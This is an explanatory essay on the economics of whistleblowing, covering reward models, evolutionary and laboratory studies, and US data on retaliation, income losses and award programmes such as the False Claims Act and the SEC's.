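Suppose the sanction is 100 and a worker who sees a crime reports it with probability 0.4, so the expected penalty is 40. An employer who would gain 60 from the crime commits it, and hires only workers who add at least 40 to profits. If a larger reward raises the probability to 0.7, the expected penalty rises to 70, which is more than the gain. The employer now stays honest when hiring a worker who adds at least 60, and otherwise hires no one and commits the crime without a witness. The larger reward therefore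 deters some crimes, but workers who add between 40 and 60 lose their jobs.

De Mot and Mungan derive the best reward when the gains from crime and the value of workers both follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The reward should make the worker report with probability

h / [s(1 + g/v)],

where h is the harm from the crime, s the sanction, g the average gain from crime and v the average value of a worker. With h = 160, s = 100 and g = v, the best probability is 80%. Raising the sanction to 150 lowers it to 53%, because a heavier penalty already frightens the employer. More surprisingly, if the average gain from crime is three times the value of a worker, it falls to 40%. In that case, a larger reward deters few additional crimes but still costs many workers their jobs. An earlier model by Givati found that the reward should rise with the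 employer's gain, but there the regulator can observe the gain.

If the regulator could observe the worker's value, the best scheme would base the reward on it. The regulator would offer a worker who adds 50 just enough to report half the time, so the employer would never have a reason to turn them away. Such a scheme would pay a clerk less than a director for the same evidence, whereas existing programmes base the reward on the offence.

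De Mot and Mungan found little direct evidence that employers hire for loyalty, and point out that employers would hide it if they did. The idea has some support, because known whistleblowers have difficulty finding work. But a large company needs staff, so the effect is probably strongest for a few sensitive posts. For example, a dishonest owner has good reason to choose a loyal accountant over a more skilled one.

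### How reporting spreads or dies out

The models so far assume that each insider calculates the best choice. Evolutionary models assume instead that people copy colleagues who are doing well, so a type of behaviour spreads when it earns more than the average. *Whistleblowing Behavior in Organizations* (Quinteros, Villena and Villena, 2020) applies this approach to an organisation with honest employees, corrupt employees, and reporters who watch their colleagues and report the corrupt ones.

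Suppose everyone earns 100 and a corrupt employee takes another 50 in bribes. Auditors catch 20% of corrupt employees. Those caught lose the bribe, pay a penalty of 40 and move to a job that pays 60. Being caught therefore lowers their payoff by 130, and corruption pays 50 − 0.2 × 130 = 24 more than honesty on average. Watching colleagues costs a reporter 5 and filing a report costs 10. A reporter catches a corrupt colleague 40% of the time and receives a reward.

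- With a reward below 82.5, corruption takes over, because even in a fully corrupt office a reporter would earn less than the people taking bribes.
- Between 82.5 and 140, the office goes round in circles. Reporters do well while corruption is common and drive it out. They then pay to watch colleagues who have nothing to hide, so honest employees who don't bother watching replace them, and corruption returns. Each swing is larger than the last.
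- Above 140, the swings die down. At a reward of 160, about 45% of staff end up honest, 8% corrupt and 46% reporters.

Better auditing can also make honesty stable without any reward. In the example, this happens once auditors catch more than about 38% of the corrupt.

Quinteros and colleagues' equations don't support two of their conclusions when rewards are large: that reporting can control corruption only where outside auditing exists, and that the three types never settle into coexistence. In the example, reporters can spread through a corrupt office without auditors if the reward exceeds 147.5. The three types can coexist if the reward, minus the cost of filing, exceeds the 130 that a corrupt employee loses when caught.

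Rewards that large could encourage staged cases, which the model leaves out. At a reward of 100, two honest employees could agree that one will take a bribe and the other will report it. The reporter would gain 90 and the other would lose 80, so together they would gain 10. Arce, in another evolutionary model, limits the reward to less than the violator's gain because of the risk of false accusations. In the example that means less than 50, which would not be enough to dislodge corruption. If the reward has to stay that low, reducing corruption will depend mainly on the auditors.

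*Modelling the Impact of Organization Structure and Whistle Blowers* (2017) presents a population model that does not depend on payoffs. Corruption spreads by contact, like a rumour, and an employee who learns of it joins in, stays honest or reports it. The organisation's ethical culture influences which of these happens, and the model includes no rewards.

### Payment in the laboratory

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested payments to whistleblowers in an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first earned money together by solving puzzles, to build some loyalty. Six other participants in each session played the public. The manager could break the law, which doubled a fund shared by the whole firm, including the employees, but cost each member of the public 2 points.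 Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee 5 points (worth $2.50) and the manager 14.

The economists varied three things: whether a reporter received a reward of 10 points, whether the public could send the reporter a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the crime had cost them money. The table shows the share of employees who chose to report.

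| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Harm visible, faces | 18% | 57% |

Reports always succeeded and nobody could retaliate, so the smallest reward that should persuade a selfish employee to report is 5 points. Such an employee would never report without the reward and always report with it. But some employees reported even though it left them worse off, and at least four in ten turned down a net gain of 5 points, perhaps out of loyalty to the manager.

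The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. It had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew of the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues didn't expect this and can only speculate about the reason. Perhaps the visible harm gave employees a moral motive, which payment weakened.

The researchers had also suspected that payment would make reporters look greedy and so weaken the effect of social approval, but it didn't. When the harm was visible, 63% of the public sent a smile to a paid reporter and 39% to an unpaid one, although a gap that size could be chance. Employees misjudged the public when the harm was hidden. The prospect of receiving smiles or frowns lowered their willingness to report by about 15 percentage points, yet more than 70% of the public sent smiles and few sent frowns.

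Each percentage in the table is based on only 20 to 34 employees, and the stakes were tiny compared with a career. The experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law. Butler and colleagues cite two other experiments on deterrence. In one, rewarding the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it strongly deterred cartels. In the other, amnesty and rewards strongly deterred one-off bribes but had less effect on people who dealt with each other repeatedly.

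Schmolke and Utikal (2016, *Whistleblowing: Incentives and Situational Determinants*) found that fines for staying silent, rewards and simple commands to report all made laboratory participants more likely to speak up. A command costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to try one before paying for reports.

Payment can also discourage reporting. In the field experiment described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could report absent colleagues in confidence. Among those who first saw examples of the penalties that absentees might face, 15% reported a colleague when no money was offered, and offering money reduced reporting. The study attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. The Santa Barbara employees were reporting a boss who had taken money from strangers, and people may be more willing to do that for pay than to cost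 a colleague part of their salary.

Money can displace a person's own reasons for doing something, an effect psychologists call motivational crowding. A programme that pays only above a threshold may be especially prone to it. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) notes that the US tax authority pays a reward only if at least $2 million is in dispute. An employee who reports a $200,000 fraud gets nothing, and may also conclude that the government doesn't much care about it.

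*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* is more reassuring, since money may have been the only motive in just one of its 30 cases. But this doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary, because the cases don't include insiders who would have spoken only for money and were offered none.

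## What reporting costs and earns in practice

Most of the payoffs in the examples so far are invented. Researchers have measured some real ones, mainly in the United States, where they can follow individual whistleblowers for years through court files and public records. Their estimates are rough and differ most on how much a whistleblower loses.

### Lawsuits under the False Claims Act

The largest study covers the False Claims Act, an 1863 law that allows private parties to bring suits on the US government's behalf, called qui tam suits, against anyone who defrauds it. The suit stays secret, usually for about two years, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. A successful whistleblower keeps 15–25% of the money recovered if the department joins, and 25–30% if it doesn't.

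Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, analysed 5,138 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. They obtained the court documents for 1,926 of them, and about 70% of the whistleblowers in those cases were employees. Before suing, 897 employees had raised the problem inside the firm. By their account, firms ignored it in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. The employees also described how the firm treated them:

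| Treatment | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Dismissed | 37% |
| Harassed | 16% |
| Threatened | 10% |
| Quit | 7% |
| Demoted | 6% |
| Suspended | 2.5% |
| No retaliation | 20–21% |

These figures probably overstate the risk for whistleblowers who sue as a group. They cover only employees whose firm already knew of their concern, while someone who went straight to court could stay anonymous while the case was secret. People suing a firm also have a reason to make its conduct look as bad as possible. Judges keep some finished cases secret, sometimes because the whistleblower still works for the firm, so the data leave out some people who kept their jobs.

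The figures are evidence against Ercole's assumption that only rejected reporters suffer. These employees described the retaliation in the lawsuit, so most of it happened before anyone knew whether the lawsuit would succeed. The stricter condition, p > (P + c)/B, therefore fits their situation better.

### Jobs and incomes afterwards

Dey and colleagues used a professional networking site to trace 89 whistleblowers who had worked for public companies. They took 1.1 years on average to find another job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. An average of eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost or left, though 42% had changed industry.

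People choose what to put on a networking site, so the researchers also used public records. They paired 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of about the same age, and where possible the same sex, who had held a similar position at the same firm at the same time. They couldn't see salaries, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Compared with their colleagues, the whistleblowers ended up in neighbourhoods where incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. On a starting income of about $75,000, that is a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property, mainly in the first year. They were no more likely than their colleagues to go bankrupt, get divorced or break the law.

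The researchers' summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, says rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses, but the paper also finds lower incomes among middle managers. Senior managers lived in richer neighbourhoods five years later, but the sample included only six.

### The lost income against the reward

Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower's expected reward is about $140,000. They multiply the share of lawsuits that end in a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual share (20%). Whistleblowers whose lawsuits settle get about $760,000 on average, and the rest get nothing.

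To compare this with a yearly loss, the loss has to be converted into a single sum today. At an interest rate of 3%, a loss of $6,500 a year for n years has a present value of

6,500 × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) / 0.03.

The loss is about $97,000 over 20 years and $127,000 over 30, both less than the $140,000 reward. But the average whistleblower waits four years for the money, which lowers its present value to $124,000, slightly less than the 30-year loss. The table shows how likely a settlement must be for suing to be worthwhile, leaving out the costs of the lawsuit itself. The actual chance of a settlement was 18.5%.

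| Years of lower income | Present value of the loss | Break-even chance, reward paid at once | Break-even chance, reward paid after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $97,000 | 13% | 14% |
| 30 | $127,000 | 17% | 19% |

So the average whistleblower roughly breaks even or does a little better, but this result is fragile. Someone earning $75,000 who spends a year out of work between jobs loses most of that sum, and neighbourhood incomes are unlikely to reflect the loss. Adding $75,000 to the 20-year loss raises it to $172,000 and the break-even chance to about 25%. The average lawsuit also has 1.33 whistleblowers, who have to share the reward. That reduces $140,000 to about $105,000 each, and their lawyers may take part of it.

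The reward estimate may also be too low. According to official totals quoted in the paper, whistleblowers filed 12,643 lawsuits from 1987 to 2018 and received more than $7 billion in rewards, or about $550,000 per lawsuit. The paper also gives an average settlement of about $15 million for the employees' lawsuits, four times the $3.8 million used in the calculation. The lower figure comes from a table of averages for court districts, which may give less weight to the few enormous cases.

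### Why the comparison can mislead

More than four in five whistleblowers receive no reward and still bear the loss, so the average reward describes almost nobody. Suppose an insider has $500,000 in savings and future earnings, and each doubling of this sum is worth the same to them. If reporting gives them an 18.5% chance of ending up $663,000 richer and an 81.5% chance of ending up $97,000 poorer, their average gain is $43,000, but they still do slightly better by staying silent.

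The income figures are also indirect. A person who takes a large pay cut but stays in the same house shows no loss in the neighbourhood data. If only one whistleblower in five had moved, an average fall of 8.6% would mean those who moved went to neighbourhoods 43% poorer. The real losses could therefore be much larger than $6,500 a year, and more concentrated. Dey and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the neighbourhood measure and the chance that whistleblowers differ in personality from coworkers who kept quiet.

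The colleagues are a good comparison for an insider who expects somebody else to expose the fraud anyway, but not for one who expects no lawsuit otherwise. If the lawsuit damaged the firm, the colleagues may have lost income too, and the whistleblower would then have lost more by suing than the comparison with them suggests.

Above all, these people could earn a reward. An employee who takes the same evidence to a newspaper faces a similar risk of losing their job but gets no share of any settlement. With a career loss of $97,000 and a 50% chance that the story leads to action, leaking is worthwhile only if the leaker values that action at $194,000 or more. At the 18.5% success rate of the lawsuits, the threshold rises to about $520,000.

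### Heavier losses in other samples

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that were revealed by someone outside the firm's management or board, more than any other group. In over a third of those cases, the employee hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 (82%) were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

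About 50% of the whistleblowers in the sample used by Dey and colleagues were dismissed, quit or were demoted. Dyck and colleagues found a higher rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even though their figure covers only 17 people. They looked at frauds large enough to become public scandals, where an institution has more to lose and the whistleblower is easier to recognise. They also counted changes of duties that an employee might not call a demotion. Their figure may be a better guide for someone considering a major leak, while the larger study by Dey and colleagues may be more useful to someone reporting an ordinary fraud against a government programme.

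They also found that exposing fraud affects careers differently depending on the job. Half of the auditors who exposed a client lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Of the 17 journalists who broke a story, 18% had a better job a year later and none had a worse one, compared with 10% and 12% of 154 journalists in similar positions. A reporter who urges a source to go public can therefore benefit from a story that harms the source's career.

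*Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, by Kenny and Fotaki, reports the heaviest losses, from a survey of 92 people who had left their role because they spoke up. The average total cost, counting lost income and new expenses, was £216,987 ($284,585), or £24,817 ($32,580) a year. The yearly figure is five times the loss Dey and colleagues estimated. Of the 60 people who gave their earnings before and after, 40 earned less afterwards and 11 earned more. Those who spent time out of work did so for an average of three and a half years.

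The survey is useful for estimating the cost of reporting, c, which the other studies don't measure.

| Cost | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Legal fees (40 people) | 17 spent under £10,000, 13 spent £10,000–100,000 and 10 spent more |
| Time (61 people) | 24 spent more than 1,000 hours on their case |
| Health care | on average £1,126 a year for physical and £1,036 for mental health |
| Retraining | on average £16,035 for those who retrained |

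A thousand hours is about half a working year, worth about $36,000 at a salary of $75,000, though most people use evenings and weekends rather than lose pay. Some interviewees said money worries had pushed them to settle with their employer instead of continuing to fight the wrongdoing. In the models, c only affects whether the insider speaks. These accounts suggest that a higher c also lowers the chance of success, because an insider who runs out of money stops.

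A few very large losses raise the survey's average. Only 42% of respondents reported total costs above £100,000 ($132,000), so the typical respondent lost less than half the average. Kenny and Fotaki found most respondents through advocacy groups and personal contacts, and suspect that these people had better support than most whistleblowers and so lost less. The sample could easily overstate losses instead, because someone who found a new job within a month has little reason to contact an advocacy group. The survey also left out anyone who reported wrongdoing and kept their job, so its average shows how severe the bad outcomes are, not the expected loss for an insider still deciding whether to report.

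### Responses to larger rewards

If insiders weigh benefits against losses, larger rewards should lead to more reports. Dey and colleagues tested this with three US appeals court decisions that each made False Claims Act lawsuits more profitable in one part of the country. In 1994 one court ended the Justice Department's power to veto a settlement in a case it hadn't joined. In 2002 another let whistleblowers recover more than they had first claimed, and in 2007 a third upheld penalties far larger than the damage. The researchers compared district courts bound by these decisions with the rest, before and after each ruling.

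The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The average district got fewer than three a year, so the increase is roughly one extra lawsuit per district every four or five years. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating each case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If larger rewards had mainly attracted liars, those shares should have fallen.

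The data also don't support companies' fear that rewards draw employees away from the compliance office. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported inside the firm didn't change, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points. Iwasaki's model predicts such a fall only when rewards are large enough for employees to prefer that the crime happens. But the data include only disputes that reached a court, so they don't show whether employees kept quiet to let a fraud grow or managers fixed problems after internal reports.

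Dyck and colleagues found a much larger effect with a cruder test. Rewards under the False Claims Act matter most in industries that bill the government, such as health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere, and a smaller share of health-care lawsuits were frivolous. Health-care workers may also speak up for other reasons, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how heavily the state regulates an industry and how many layers of management its firms have.

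### Responses to the danger of dismissal

The punishment side of the condition is harder to test, since few laws change only the punishment. Unemployment benefits come close because they make dismissal less damaging but have nothing to do with whether a report is true.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were true. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little outside monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. Unemployment benefits replace some of the income a fired worker loses but don't protect the job, so a worker can't use a false complaint to keep it, as participants in the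 Hamburg experiments could.

According to *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022), at least one US worker in 28 reports sexual harassment in anonymous surveys each year, but only one in 11,000 files a formal charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. That is about one charge for every 390 people harassed. Retaliation featured in 52% of the cases filed in 2000 and 72% of those filed in 2015, while the number of charges fell by 37%.

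The economists can't count unfiled charges, so they infer them. In their model, a victim files only if the harassment is severe enough to justify the risk of dismissal. When dismissal becomes more damaging, victims of milder harassment stop filing first, and the remaining charges are stronger on average. An increase in the share of charges that the commission finds to have merit is therefore a sign that more victims are staying silent.

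In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20, so the most a person could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. The share of harassment charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, more than 30% higher than in comparable states. Suppose the share rose from 23% to 30% and no strong charge disappeared. The 23 strong charges in every original 100 would then be 30% of about 77, so 23 charges would have disappeared. If some strong charges disappeared too, the number would be higher. Meanwhile, the average quality of the charges the commission received would have improved.

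A loss of $7,000 is much smaller than a career loss of $97,000, yet it seems to have changed many people's decisions. Workers who live pay cheque to pay cheque may care more about the first few months without income than about the next 20 years, and a present value calculated at a 3% discount rate does not reflect this.

The inference depends on harassment not getting worse when workers have fewer alternatives. That is doubtful, since a boss who knows that an employee can't afford to leave may go further. In the same paper, Google searches about workplace harassment rise and fall with the unemployment rate, while formal charges hardly move. Dahl and Knepper interpret this as more harassment and more silence during recessions. If the extra harassment was also more severe, the share of charges with merit would have risen even without more silence. North Carolina also cut taxes soon afterwards,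 which should have made jobs easier to find and reduced the measured effect. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026.

Dahl and Knepper cite other research that fits the same pattern. Serious workplace injuries fell by 12% in states that introduced protection for whistleblowers in the 1970s and 1980s. A federal immigration programme that raised the risk of deportation made Hispanic workers less likely to complain about working conditions, and their injuries increased.

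### Responses to news that somebody acted

An insider's estimate of the chance of success matters as much as the payoffs, and many insiders are pessimistic. In a survey of almost 4,000 employees, about half thought that regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies, and 59% expected somebody to reveal their identity even if they reported anonymously. Heese and Leonelli (2025) cite this survey in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* and ask whether publicity changes such beliefs.

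Researchers measured how publicity affects tips by using a rule at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency. The agency issued a press release about a violation only if the penalty exceeded a set amount, so violations were publicised in some counties and not in others. After each of 554 press releases, tips about firms in the same industry and county rose by about 15%. The increase lasted around six months and added about 400 tips. It was concentrated after press releases that mentioned the agency's whistleblower programme and after those that news outlets covered. Tips rose only on subjects related to the published violation.

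The press releases did not change anyone's legal protection, so they probably worked by raising the perceived chance of success. The payoff condition can explain why they had an effect mainly in states with strong unions. In the earlier example, the break-even probability was 36% at a punishment of 40 and 53% at a punishment of 90. If news of a fine raises both insiders' estimates of the chance of success from 30% to 45%, only the better-protected one speaks.

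The additional tips led to about 172 more inspections and 845 more violations found. Heese and Leonelli also credit the press releases with preventing 144 injuries, but that number is doubtful. Their printed calculation uses a 0.48% fall in the injury rate, which would prevent only one or two injuries. Preventing 144 would take a 48% fall, which is hard to believe from fewer than one additional tip per press release.

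### Awards and orders since 2024

Rewards depend on policy and can change quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards whistleblowers only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. According to Whistleblower Network News, a site that covers these programmes, the SEC awarded $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded $60 million to 48 people, an average of $1.25 million each, and turned down 275 others. It received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those, it made about three awards for every 1,000 tips. This is only a rough guide to an insider's chances, because awards usually follow tips from earlier years. More than half the tips concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers, which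 outsiders can often spot, so an insider with documents probably has better odds than this rate suggests.

The report also shows how a successful whistleblower can receive less than expected. The SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower reported too late and four because the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or profited from it. One person earned an award but received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money from the wrongdoer.

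The decline continued at first. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, nevertheless describes the average award as the smallest ever. That total averages about $3.5 million per person, well above the previous year's average, so the headline can be right only about the typical award, and only if a few large awards made up most of the total.

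Compensation for retaliation is slower and smaller. OSHA, the safety agency, announced in October 2024 that a federal judge had ordered the railway company CSX Transportation to pay $453,000 to two employees and reinstate them. The company had illegally dismissed them after they raised safety concerns in 2017. Split equally, that is about $226,000 each, or $32,000 for each of the seven years since 2017. That would more than cover the yearly loss that Dey and colleagues found, but not the wages of someone who had been out of work the whole time.
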